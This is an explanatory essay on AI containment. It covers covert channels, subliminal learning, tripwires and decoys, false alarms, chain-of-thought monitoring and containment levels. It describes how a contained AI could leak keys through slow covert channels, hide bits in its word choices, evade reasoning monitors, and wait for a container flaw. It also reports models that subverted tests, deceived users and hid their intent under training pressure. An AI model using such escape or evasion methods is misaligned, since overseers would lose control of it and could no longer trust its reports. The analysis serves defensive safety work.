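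Babcock and colleagues cite this experiment in their 2017 guidelines, where they list hardware that acts as a radio among the "extreme strategies" on which futurists have speculated, along with log messages that hack the brains of their readers. They say such attacks may seem unlikely and turn to ordinary software flaws as the more pressing concern. Unlike the brain hack, though, the radio attack has been demonstrated, since Guri and colleagues built their transmitter and measured its range.

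The experiment falls well short of an AI escape, because human researchers wrote the program and set up the receiver. A contained system would have to discover the effect or know about it from training, and then find someone nearby with a suitable radio. Shielding the room and keeping radio equipment away would make this much harder.

### What a slow channel can carry

How much a covert channel matters depends on the amount of data the attacker wants to send. A model's weights, the numbers it has learned in training, might take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, while a modern encryption key has 256 bits. At one bit per second, sending the weights would take about 250,000 years and sending the key would take a little over four minutes.

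| Capacity in bits per second | 256-bit key | Command of 100 characters | One terabyte of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.5 million years |
| 1 | 4.3 minutes | 13 minutes | 250,000 years |
| 100 | 2.6 seconds | 8 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 10,000 | 0.03 seconds | 0.08 seconds | 25 years |
| 1 billion (a fast network connection) | almost instant | almost instant | 2.2 hours |

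(The command uses eight bits per character, which compression would reduce.)

Slowing a channel therefore protects large files very well. Even compressed to a quarter of their size, the weights would take more than 60,000 years to send at one bit per second. The same reasoning supports the limits that some AI laboratories now place on the rate at which data can leave their networks. But a channel that meets even the strictest of the old thresholds can still carry keys, passwords and short commands.

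A leaked key may also undo the protection of the weights. If a covert channel leaks a 256-bit key that opens a network connection to the computer storing them, an accomplice can copy the weights in a few hours. A laboratory that has reduced every covert channel to one bit per second therefore still has to make sure that nothing short enough to leak would open a faster route.

The best defence for a short secret is to keep it away from the contained system. If the system needs a key, the operators can replace it often. With hourly replacement, a channel slower than about 0.07 bits per second can leak only part of a 256-bit key before it expires.

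Covert channels can also carry information into a contained system. Gligor's example is a program that prints a company's checks and receives covert instructions from a user who isn't authorized to give them. If an AI system were behaving well only because it was being tested, a single bit from outside might be enough to tell it that the test was over, and it could then stop. No experiment has shown a contained system using such a signal, but slowing a channel would hardly prevent it, because one bit could still get through.

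### What the containment proposals offer

The proposals for AI containment borrowed the term "covert channel" from this older work, but took much less of its method.

| Proposal | Names covert channels? | Method for finding them? | Estimate of their capacity? | Test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, 2012 | Yes, in the definition of the confinement problem | No | No, though it limits permitted answers to a few bits | No |
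| Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012 | Treats physical isolation in general | No | No | No |
| Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016 | Yes, including radio interference and data left for a later test | No | No | Partly: a security researcher takes the AI system's place |
| Babcock and colleagues, 2017 | Yes, including power use and hidden messages in images | No | No | No |

Yampolskiy comes closest to estimating a capacity, but his limit applies only to the permitted answers. If a system may send ten bits an hour in its answers but can also send one bit per second by varying its processor use, the covert channel carries 360 times as much.

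The 2017 guidelines come closest to admitting the gap. They mention that a system could adjust its calculations so that a graph of its power use contained a message, and they presume there are other methods nobody has thought of yet. They call for future research into all possible side channels and into how much information a system could safely communicate.

A design for "heavy" containment should not omit covert-channel analysis, because such containment is supposed to hold against a superintelligent system. There is still a reasonable case for the proposals' priorities, and the analysis can come later. A flaw in a hypervisor may let a system out at full network speed, while a covert channel may give it a few bits per second and requires somebody to receive them. A developer with a limited budget should probably fix the hypervisor first.

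Developers could start the old procedure fairly easily by listing everything the AI system's computer shares with other computers, including storage, power supplies and logging software. Then they could put one test program inside the container and another outside, and measure how long the two took to exchange a 256-bit key. The security researcher in the 2016 proposal could look for channels missing from the list. A successful exchange would reveal a problem before the AI system exploited it, but a failed one would not prove the container safe, because a more capable system might find a better channel.

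### Messages hidden in ordinary output

Even if every physical and timing channel were closed, a model could still hide messages in the output that people want. Lampson saw that a program could hide a message in a legitimate bill, and language models produce far more text than a bill contains. If a technical answer has fifty places where two wordings are equally good, the model's choices could carry 50 bits without making the answer any worse. Six such answers would be enough for a 256-bit key.

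Operators could have another program rewrite the model's answer, much as they could shuffle the options in a list of permitted answers. Rewriting destroys a code that depends on particular words, but not one that depends on which facts the model mentions, and it may introduce errors. Such codes work only if a reader knows them.

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect that needs no agreed code, which they called subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment and repeat it with variations in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats. They ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers, and discard any answer that contains anything except numbers and separators. Then they train a second model, the student, on the remaining answers. When they ask the student for its favorite animal, it sometimes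 answers "cat", although the lists it was trained on contain neither the teacher's instruction nor any mention of an animal.

Cloud and colleagues found this transfer only when the teacher and student had the same base model, the trained model from which developers make specialized versions. Training on the numbers seems to move the student's weights toward the teacher's because both models started from the same weights. The finding suggests that the numbers do not contain a message that anyone could learn to read.

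Nief and colleagues tested how robust the effect is, mainly on a small Qwen model from Alibaba. They trained each student on 10,000 lists and then asked it 50 differently worded questions, 100 times each. They trained most of the students with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. A number called the rank sets the size of the addition. For a square table of 16 million weights, an addition of rank 8 has only 64,000 adjustable numbers.

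Before training, the Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of its answers at rank 32, but only 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small set of added weights, the effect disappeared for the animals they tested. The best rank varied from one animal to another, and a preference for dolphins did not transfer at any rank.

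The effect depended just as much on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before a user's question. In one case, Nief and colleagues trained the student with a prompt that called it ChatGPT. The student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when given the same prompt, but in 0.9% when given Qwen's usual prompt.

They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable channel. This is somewhat reassuring, because a model trying to influence its successor could not rely on the channel. But the instability also makes testing unreliable. A developer who tested the student only with Qwen's usual prompt would have found no sign of the wolves, while a customer who used the other prompt would have seen them almost every time.

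Nief and colleagues' explanation may not cover every case. They found the effect in Qwen and in Google's Gemma 3, but not in Meta's Llama 3.1. Cloud and colleagues had found it reliably in several OpenAI models, which they trained through the company's service. OpenAI does not give details of how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether it uses LoRA or whether the effect would disappear without it.

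Subliminal learning is an extremely slow covert channel. If the teacher can pass on a preference for one of 32 animals, it sends 5 bits in 10,000 lists. As with the encryption key, so few bits could still matter, because a harmful trait might be as easy to specify as a favorite animal. The teachers in these experiments were told to love an animal and then continued lists of numbers. They were not trying to influence a student, and the results do not show that a contained system could choose which trait to pass on.

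The receiver must also be a model that is being trained on the numbers. A person who reads them, or a model that only processes them, learns nothing about wolves. The risk arises when developers train another model with the same base on a contained system's output. They can avoid it by choosing a different base or by not training on the output. Checking the output's content is not enough, because the lists in the experiments had already passed a filter that allowed only numbers.

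Nief and colleagues also report a defence that Schrodi and colleagues discovered. The transfer stopped when Schrodi and colleagues excluded from training the points in the lists where the teacher and the student would have predicted different continuations. This loses nothing of value when the data are random numbers, but in useful training data those points are probably the ones the developers wanted the student to learn from.

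## Tripwires and intrusion detection

Developers can't show that they have found every covert channel or fixed every flaw in a container, so they also need to notice when the system inside tries to use one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom treated such detection as a separate method of control. He described a tripwire as a mechanism that runs diagnostic tests on an AI system, possibly without its knowledge, and shuts the system down if it finds signs of dangerous activity. Programmers can then study the recordings and change the system or its environment before restarting it.

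According to a summary published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom's tripwires respond to behavior, ability or content. A behavior tripwire might detect an attempt at radio communication. An ability tripwire shuts the system down if regular tests show that it is improving unexpectedly fast or approaching a dangerous level of skill. A content tripwire reacts to suspicious changes inside the system, such as a change in how it represents its final goals.

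Ability tripwires can trigger too late, because a system that a test shows to be dangerous may already be able to resist shutdown. Operators therefore have to set the limit well below the level of ability they consider dangerous, without knowing exactly where that level is.

### Technical and semantic tripwires

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues divide tripwires by how much the designer has to know about the system's thinking. A technical tripwire depends only on how the system runs, and may react to code running where it shouldn't, unexpected network traffic or a change the system has made to itself. A semantic tripwire depends on what the system is thinking or planning, so its designer has to know how the system represents those thoughts or plans.

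*The AGI Containment Problem* proposes a technical tripwire that inspects a virtual machine from outside and looks for code that is not on an approved list. If the Mario system broke out of its emulator and ran its own code, the tripwire could halt the machine without using any information about Mario or the system's goals. A coding agent has to run new code, so its operators could instead list the network addresses it needs and set an alarm for traffic to any other address.

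If a system's reasoning contained a plan to falsify a test so that its developers would think it safe, a semantic tripwire could halt the system before it carried out the plan, whereas a technical tripwire has to wait until the system does something. Babcock and colleagues compare the semantic kind to the "assert" statement in programming, which stops a program if a condition that should be true is false. The condition here would be that the current plan does not involve deceiving the developers. This is easy to write in English, but in 2017 nobody could write it in code, because nobody knew what algorithms an advanced system would use. Babcock and colleagues therefore advised researchers to work on technical tripwires first.

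*Catching Treacherous Turn* (Turchin, 2021) lists many possible triggers, including a sudden growth in memory use and an attempt by the system to read its own source code. It also suggests training a small neural network on the system's normal behavior to raise an alarm when that behavior changes. The system would find such a detector hard to study because nobody would have written down exactly what sets it off. For the same reason, the operators would get an alarm with no explanation.

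### False escape routes

A honeypot is a false opportunity that operators set up to see who takes it. Bostrom's example is a network port that seems to lead to the internet but actually leads to a shutdown switch. Turchin adds decoy source code and an apparently easy way to get more memory.

A honeypot should raise few false alarms, because ordinary work gives a system little reason to touch it. This is less true of today's agents. A coding agent that needs to download software may try every connection it can find, including the decoy, to finish its task. Its operators would still want to know about this, but they would be wrong to conclude that the agent was trying to escape. They could learn more by leaving the decoy in place during tasks that don't require a network.

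Turchin expects decoys to work only on systems of limited intelligence, since a more advanced one would predict the traps. If a system ignores a decoy, the operators can rule out only that it wanted to escape and failed to recognize the trap. They can't tell whether it recognized the trap or had no interest in escaping.

Decoys may still protect a container if the system suspects that they exist but can't identify them. Suppose a container has one real flaw and nine decoys that look just like it. A system that picks one at random has a 10% chance of getting out and a 90% chance of setting off an alarm, so it may well decide not to try. The operators have to keep the decoys convincing and make sure their designs stay out of the training data.

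### Where to put the detectors

Tripwires, like the intrusion detectors in a layered container, belong in an outer layer that the system can neither read nor alter. An ordinary assert statement sits inside the program it checks, so a system that can rewrite its own program can delete the check, and one that can only read its program can learn what to avoid. A program on the host can inspect a virtual machine from such an outer layer, as long as the system hasn't broken out of the virtual machine. For records of the system's reasoning, Turchin proposes sending a continuous copy to a remote store that nobody can modify.

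Even without access to the outer layer, a capable system could infer that the detectors exist, because careful researchers would install some.

An AI system would have to guess which actions set off the tripwires, and it can't safely experiment to find out. Without detection, it could learn from failed escape attempts without risk. If the operators are monitoring for such attempts, a failure may alert them, and they can stop the system and erase any progress it has made.

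Suppose each escape attempt has a 10% chance of success, and each failure has a 90% chance of setting off an alarm, after which the operators stop the system for good. Each attempt then has a 10% chance of ending in escape and an 81% chance (0.9 × 0.9) of ending in an alarm. In the remaining 9% of cases, the system can try again. Its chance of ever escaping is therefore 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.81), or about 11%. Without the detector, it could keep trying until it succeeded. A detector that caught only half of the failures would still limit the chance to about 18%.

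The detector therefore doesn't have to be very good if the system's first attempt usually fails. When the first attempt succeeds, the detector protects only if the operators can respond before the system does any harm. In some of the 2026 incidents, the operators noticed too late.

### When most alarms are false

These figures leave out false alarms, which are the main difficulty in practice. Suppose developers run an agent a million times, and it tries to escape in ten of those runs. Their detector catches 90% of escape attempts and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of the other runs. It would catch nine of the ten attempts but also raise about 1,000 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred alarms would be real.

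In general, if a fraction *p* of runs contain a real attempt, the detector catches a fraction *d* of them, and it raises a false alarm in a fraction *f* of innocent runs, then the share of alarms that are real is *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*). When *p* is tiny, the result depends mostly on *f*. A perfect detection rate would raise the number of real alarms in the example only from nine to ten. Reducing false alarms helps much more:

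| False-alarm rate | False alarms in a million runs | Real alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 10 | 9 | 47% |
| 0.0001% | 1 | 9 | 90% |

People commit the base-rate fallacy when they trust an alarm too much because they forget how rare real attacks are. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that, under reasonable assumptions, the false-alarm rate is what limits a detector's performance. In a later version, Axelsson warned that developers may sometimes be unable to achieve a low enough rate.

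A detector can easily avoid missing anything by always raising an alarm, or avoid false alarms by never raising one. *Intrusion Detection*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Texas at Austin, makes this point and warns that people may disable or ignore a system that raises frequent false alarms. Babcock and colleagues worry that AI developers might do the same, and think the effect could be disastrous. If each of the 1,009 alarms takes twenty minutes to review, one person will need more than eight weeks of full-time work to get through them. She will typically see about a hundred false alarms for each real one, so she will probably come to expect the next alarm to be false too.

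A second detector can reduce false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and their errors are unrelated, developers who count an alarm only when both detectors flag a run will get about one false alarm in a million runs and catch about eight of the ten attempts. But if both detectors react to the same innocent behavior, such as an unusually large download, the false alarms it causes will remain.

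False alarms are also a much smaller problem in the kind of test that the containment proposals were designed for. If researchers test a suspicious system 100 times and it tries to escape in ten of those runs, the original detector will catch nine attempts and probably raise no false alarms. So false alarms are mainly a problem for companies that run huge numbers of agents and expect very few to misbehave.

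According to IT Brief Australia, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of runs by its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to human reviewers. That is fewer than one alert per 10,000 runs, a manageable number. Many of the alerts came from OpenAI staff deliberately testing the system. Apart from any tests, no conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming.

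It is harder to know what the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported as a problem. This is encouraging, but employees can report only what they notice, so the figures would not include any misbehavior that both they and the monitor missed.

### What an alarm should trigger

*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* explains that acting on every alarm is expensive for a company when most are false, but that a company that ignores its alarms gets no benefit from its detector. The paper analyzes policies of waiting before responding to an alarm. An AI could do a great deal of damage during that time, so its operators would have to pause the system before waiting.

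In the example of a million runs, halting the agent at every alarm would interrupt about one run in a thousand, and most users could start again. Human review would take the most work. Developers could therefore let the detector halt runs automatically, use a program to sort the halted runs, and send only the most suspicious ones to people. Stopping all runs of a model would be far more disruptive, so developers would presumably want a confirmed attempt before doing that. An automatic halt can also cause harm if it interrupts an agent that is moving files or repairing a server.

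A reset should come after the review, or at least after someone has saved a copy of the system and its records. If the operators reset first, they lose the evidence of what the system tried to do, and can't correct the fault that allowed it.

Reviewing the evidence also carries some risk. Turchin points out that a superintelligent system might design its failure so that people reading its logs would help it escape. Babcock and colleagues suggest that detectors may need to censor the details of what happened. This would make sense for a system good at persuasion, but a reviewer who knows only that something happened can hardly tell a real alarm from a false one. With today's agents, false alarms seem a more pressing problem than manipulation of reviewers.

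What developers do after a real alarm matters most. Bostrom warned that a tripwire adds no safety if impatient managers switch the system back on, or make a token change that stops the alarm from going off next time. In the earlier example, a system had an 11% chance of escaping before its first alarm. If the operators restart it unchanged after each of the first nine alarms, its chance of escaping rises to about 69%.

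Practice may make a good response more likely. Babcock and colleagues recommend outside supervision of the system, with varied drills to test it. If operators regularly plant realistic attempts among the alarms, reviewers can't assume every alarm is false, and the operators learn how many planted attempts the reviewers miss.

### Reading a model's reasoning

In 2021, Turchin still described semantic tripwires as something for future systems, because machine-learning systems then had no "thought stream" that people could read. His proposal concerned the "treacherous turn", Bostrom's term for the moment when an AI system that has seemed cooperative begins to act against its owners. Turchin credits the AI researcher Ben Goertzel with observing that a system can't start hiding its thoughts until it has decided to. The decision itself should therefore be visible. A second, simpler AI system could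 read the thought stream continuously and halt the first system when it found such a decision. The reader would have to be a machine because the opportunity might last only a millisecond.

This argument works only if the system has a readable plan. Turchin notes that a chess program can defeat a person by searching through possible moves, without a readable plan. A system may also do harm without deception. The Mario system might reason openly about a flaw in its emulator, treating it as part of the game, and a tripwire that detects only deception would not go off.

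Reasoning models have since made a version of the idea practical. Before answering, they work through a problem in a written chain of thought, which another model can read. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), this method detected models that subverted the tests in coding tasks, deceived users or gave up when a problem was too hard. Developers can use it without knowing how a model represents its plans, which was the obstacle in 2017, but they need the written reasoning to reflect what the model is going to do.

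OpenAI's researchers also tried penalizing models for "bad thoughts" during training. Most of the misbehavior continued, and the models learned to hide their intent. If a developer responds to an alarm by training the model not to write forbidden plans, the training may therefore disable the tripwire and leave the behavior in place.

Gizmodo reports that several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a 2025 paper that called monitoring a model's chain of thought valuable but "fragile". For a time, the evidence was fairly reassuring. OpenAI tested whether reasoning models could control what they wrote in their chains of thought and found that they struggled to, which made it less likely that a model could hide a plan.

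The situation had worsened by September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra says that monitors are less able to detect misbehavior from the model's reasoning than they were with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. It evaded detection in some tests that pushed it to do so. OpenAI concludes that models of this class could evade its chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions.

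OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It found no evidence that Astra hides messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, and in its other evaluations Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misaligned behavior.

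That last figure is hard to interpret because the number of flags would fall if the model misbehaved less or if the monitor missed more. I would not dismiss the improvement, since OpenAI's monitors see the model's actions as well as its reasoning, and the other evaluations support the explanation that the model misbehaves less. But as monitorability declines, a low number of flags becomes weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model without relying on its chain of thought.

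Changes in how companies build models may make the problem worse. Astra reportedly uses a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so the model can do more of its reasoning before it writes anything down. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) they were alarmed, less by Astra itself than because other companies might take the technique further, until no human could read a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organization, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

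Bostrom suggested in 2014 that developers might avoid designs whose thinking nobody can inspect. But these opaque designs can be more efficient, so a company that gives them up alone may fall behind its competitors. A technical tripwire would still work on an opaque model, but it could react only after the model had begun to act.

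## Containment levels and the limits of any guarantee

Most barriers and detectors slow the work down, so developers can't use all of them on every system. They have to decide how much containment a system needs and how far to trust that containment.

### Light, medium and heavy containment

*The AGI Containment Problem* grades containment measures by what they cost developers. Babcock and colleagues added most of the examples a year later.

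| Grade | Cost in the 2016 paper | Examples in the 2017 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Light | About as much trouble as using a software library | Virtual machines, firewalls, software sandboxes |
| Medium | A noticeable loss of performance or ease of development | Preventing the system from accumulating information about its researchers between runs; outside supervision, tested with drills; instruction-level emulation; specialized hardware |
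| Heavy | A severe loss of performance, ease of development or usefulness | A few yes/no questions with shuffled answers; running the system under encryption; a data center in a very inaccessible place |

The 2016 paper argued that researchers who still needed breakthroughs to reach human-level AI did not need more than light containment and would not adopt more. It said light containment would probably be too weak for a system that had shown it could improve itself. According to the guidelines, light containment is also useful for holding a system whose developers have not yet noticed that they have made a breakthrough.

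The 2017 guidelines also define heavy containment as containment that developers have strong theoretical reason to believe even a superintelligence could not circumvent. Babcock's slides for *The AGI Containment Problem* similarly reserve it for cases where "nothing but a provable guarantee of security will do". Light and medium containment are still defined by cost. Turchin's summary of the guidelines instead ranks containment by strength, with heavy containment working on a superintelligence and light containment working only on limited systems.

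The cost of a containment measure often doesn't match its strength. A data center in the Arctic is expensive and keeps visitors away, but if it has a network link, the system inside could exploit a software flaw as easily as it could anywhere else. The burden of a measure also depends on what the owners want from the system. Limiting it to one bit of output is no loss if they only want to know which of two drugs to test, but the same limit would make a coding agent useless. Some measures are also hard to place on the scale. The guidelines list instruction-level emulation as medium, although they note its heavy computational burden, and nobody has proved that it would contain a superintelligence.

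A laboratory that treats the two scales as one may assume that a burdensome container is a strong one, or neglect an easy precaution because it is only "light". The guidelines assume that a heavier system includes all the layers of a lighter one, which would prevent the second mistake, but neither definition requires this. A laboratory could limit a system to yes/no questions, the strictest measure in the table, and run it on a networked computer with no security updates. It would be clearer to record separately how much of a burden each measure is, which routes it closes and how skilled an attacker it should stop.

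### What competition allows

Babcock and colleagues expect researchers to accept modest costs if they know they may be dealing with a human-level system. But in a race, anyone who used heavy containment would fall behind. Babcock and colleagues think there is a good chance that responsible researchers would adopt measures that keep costs "within the same order of magnitude", meaning an increase of less than about tenfold.

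Even this limit seems too generous in a close race. If containment doubles the length of a one-year project, a rival who starts six months later without containment will finish six months earlier. But developers may not need containment throughout the project. Suppose dangerous tests take up 2% of the computing budget, and a container makes them ten times as expensive. The total budget then rises by 18%. So developers might accept a measure for short tests that none of them would accept for everyday work, and such tests are the main purpose of containment.

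Turchin is less hopeful. He estimates that a complete containment system might take years of work by hundreds or even thousands of people and cost billions of dollars. He also points out that a developer that contains its own AI does nothing to stop other developers' systems, and may give less careful developers an advantage.

### Four levels of defence from nuclear engineering

Turchin's own scheme orders measures by the stage of an accident at which they work. He modelled it on nuclear power plants, which have to control a chain reaction where each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split more. He compares the reaction to an AI system that gets better at improving itself as it improves.

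| Level | In a nuclear plant | For an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Safe design | Fuel containing too little of the right kind of uranium for a nuclear explosion | Goals and an architecture that make dangerous behavior less likely |
| Active control | Detectors that trigger emergency rods to stop the reaction | Limits on self-improvement, and tripwires for signs that the system is turning against its owners |
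| Barriers | A concrete building around the reactor | Isolation from the internet and the rest of the outside world |
| Outside measures | An exclusion zone and iodine tablets | Attempts to stop a system that has escaped, such as switching off networks |

Turchin relies mostly on safe design and active control. He thinks a developer who needs the barriers has probably already failed, and he gives the barriers "something like" a 10% chance of stopping a malevolent system. He therefore wants operators to keep an AI at a steady level of ability, as reactor operators keep power steady. He suggests the ability of about ten people working together, which he calls an intuitive bet, and considers anything above the ability of a thousand people unsafe.

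The analogy is weakest for the outside measures because, as Turchin acknowledges, contamination decreases with distance while an escaped AI could gain resources as it spread. Chernobyl also shows that safety measures can add to the danger. Its emergency rods briefly increased the reaction when they entered the reactor, and the disaster happened during a safety exercise.

To estimate the strength of the whole scheme, Turchin supposes that it has 30 measures and that each fails 90% of the time. The probability that all of them fail would then be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. This assumes that the measures fail independently, which may not be true. Turchin also mentions that Yudkowsky objects to multiplying many small probabilities because an agent powerful enough to get through one stage may be able to get through all of them.

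### The case for limited use

A barrier that would eventually fail may still last long enough if its owners rarely use the system behind it. If each use carries a risk *p*, the chance of getting through *n* uses safely is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Turchin imagines people asking a powerful oracle 1,000 questions in total, with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disastrous error each time. The chance of no disaster is then 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. At the same risk per question, it falls to 37% for 10,000 questions and to less than 1 in 20,000 for 100,000 questions.

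He thinks 1,000 uses might be enough because most tasks don't require such a powerful system. Its owners could, for example, ask it once to write a specialized program that searches for drugs, and then use only that program. They would still have to trust the program, which is a much longer answer than a choice between two drugs.

Companies now run agents far more often than this. OpenAI's monitor covered tens of millions of runs in five months, and even ten million would average about 1,000 every 22 minutes. If each of those ten million runs had a 1 in 10,000 chance of failure, OpenAI should expect 1,000 failures. To have a 90% chance of none, it would need to reduce the risk to about 1 in 95 million per run. Turchin counts each move of a chess program as a separate use, so a single agent run may also count as many uses. By that standard, five coding tasks of 200 commands each would use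 up the allowance of 1,000.

Turchin's 1 in 10,000 is the risk from a system capable of causing a catastrophe, so it doesn't imply that today's agents are about to cause one. He thinks people could run an oracle of average human intelligence a billion times without its taking over the world, and a coding agent's failure may be no worse than a deleted file. But companies can't use his argument to justify a moderately reliable container if they keep making agents more capable without running them less often. He expects any containment system to break eventually if millions of AI systems run for many years.

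The risk per use is also hard to establish. To be 95% confident that it is no higher than 1 in 10,000, developers would need about 30,000 uses without a failure, which is thirty times as many as the plan allows. They could test a weaker system instead, but they would have to assume that the stronger one fails no more often.

The formula also assumes that failures happen at random. Suppose a mistake leaves the container open in 1 of every 1,000 uses, and the system tries to escape in 1 of every 10 uses without knowing whether the container is open. The risk per use is then 1 in 10,000, as in Turchin's example, and the chance of an escape in 1,000 uses is about 10%. If the system can recognize an open container and waits for one, the risk per use rises to 1 in 1,000, and the chance of an escape in 1,000 uses rises to about 63%. The system would also make no failed attempts that could set off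 an alarm before it escaped.

Resetting the system after each use would not help if it followed the same rule every time. Limiting the number of uses would still help, because the system would have fewer chances to find the container open. Over 100 uses, the patient system's chance of escaping would be about 10%.

### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Biosafety levels set the precautions for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, from level 1 to the strictest, level 4. In 2023 Anthropic based its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on them, as part of a voluntary policy on catastrophic risk. At first an ASL could describe either a model or its safeguards. Since October 2024 the term has meant only the safeguards, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes as sets of technical and operational measures.

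| Level | Kind of system | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| ASL-1 | Poses no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program | No special safeguards |
| ASL-2 | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities | Training to refuse harmful requests, rules for users, and security against opportunistic thieves |
| ASL-3 | Could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons | Programs that block dangerous requests, access controls, tests by people trying to defeat the safeguards, and stronger security against theft |
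| ASL-4 | Could give much greater help with weapons or AI research | Anthropic left the details to a later edition |

The original policy also included a promise to stop. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. (GovAI is a research organization that studies AI policy.)

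The February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs) only to describe the protections that the company maintains for existing models. Anthropic had found it too rigid to list the controls that future models would need. For those models, the policy now describes the argument a developer would have to make, and the attackers it would have to cover, to show that the risk is low.

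The company also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and said it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argued that if one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace. Babcock and colleagues made much the same argument about heavy containment in 2017, but here a developer used it to explain its own policy.

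Anthropic still promises to delay highly capable models in some circumstances. If it has clear evidence that it is ahead of all its competitors, it will wait until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is under control, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have good safeguards, it will wait until its own are at least as good. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases. But Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to know whether one of these situations applies.

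The comparison with biosafety is misleading in one respect, because a biosafety laboratory is built mainly to contain an organism, while ASL-3 mostly guards against people. Its security measures protect the model's weights from thieves, and its other safeguards stop customers from using the model to make weapons. Some of these measures may also make it harder for a model to escape, but meeting the ASL-3 standard does not certify that the model is contained.

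An earlier threshold, in Anthropic's 2023 policy, was closer to containment. It would have required stronger safeguards for a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. In 2024 Anthropic turned this threshold into a "checkpoint". Reaching it leads to more tests and faster preparation but does not automatically raise the safety level. The company had concluded that such abilities, at the degree it first considered, did not call for ASL-3.

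In May 2025 Anthropic stated that ASL-3 security did not have to stop sophisticated insiders. It explained that the main danger from models able to automate some AI research was sabotage inside the company, which generally doesn't depend on anyone stealing the weights. Protecting the weights from theft does little to stop a model that employees have already given access to their systems.

The 2026 policy treats such sabotage as a separate risk, outside the ASLs. It recommends that the industry use some combination of dividing up access, reviewing code, restricting and monitoring what models do inside a company, and showing that models are unable or unlikely to do serious damage. Anthropic promises to report on its own models' abilities and tendencies and on its monitoring. It also plans to keep records of all critical AI development and have AI search them for worrying behavior by employees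 or models. This is closer to intrusion detection than to containment. We therefore cannot infer from a model's ASL-3 protection whether it could get out of its sandbox.

### Running an AI under encryption

None of these schemes comes with a proof of security. In *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano (2010) proposed a container that might have one. It would run a dangerous AI under homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer process data without being able to read it.

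Suppose you hide the numbers 3 and 4 by adding a secret number, 5,170, to each. You give 5,173 and 5,174 to someone else, who adds them and returns 10,347. You subtract the secret number twice and get 7, although the other person never saw 3, 4 or 7. This toy version is insecure and can only add. A fully homomorphic scheme can carry out any computation on encrypted data, including running an entire program. Ordinary encryption can't do this. As Schneier explains in *Homomorphic Encryption Breakthrough*, if you double a number encrypted with AES, a standard cipher, and then decrypt the result, you get gibberish.

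In Christiano's scheme, the operators encrypt the AI and all the information it needs, then run it on a computer that does not hold the secret key, so its answer is encrypted too. They destroy the AI, and a program checks the answer without decrypting it. The check produces one encrypted bit, which the operators decrypt to learn whether the answer passed. If it did not, they never read the answer.

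Whatever the AI computes, the computer carries out the same kind of scrambled arithmetic. If the AI could make a detectable difference to the outside world, an observer could tell it apart from an encrypted harmless program, and the encryption would be broken. The scheme would therefore close covert channels that nobody had listed, such as messages sent by varying the computer's power use. Operators also wouldn't need to hide information from the AI, since it couldn't use what it knew about them until they read its answer.

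The guarantee depends on some mathematical problems being as hard as cryptographers believe, and on keeping the key well away from the AI. Christiano warns that a computer using the key may leak some of it as radiation, which a sufficiently powerful AI might exploit. For anyone who wants to be exceptionally cautious, he suggests using a quantum computer for the work that involves the key.

Christiano described the known methods for running an encrypted AI system as very inefficient, though he expected them to improve over years and decades. If encryption made the system 1,000 times slower, a computation that normally took a day would take almost three years. That is far beyond the tenfold increase that developers in a race might accept. Interest in the idea has continued, but *Planning to build a cryptographic box with perfect secrecy* (2023) only presented a plan.

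Even if the box were perfect and cost nothing to run, the operators would have to decrypt an answer to get any benefit. This is safest when there is only one right answer and a program can recognize it. If they ask for the prime factors of a large number, the program can check the answer by multiplying them, and the AI's only choice is whether to answer correctly. If 1,024 answers would pass the check, the AI can send 10 bits of information by choosing among them. An agent would be much harder to run this way, because the operators would have to check and decrypt every command before it could take effect.

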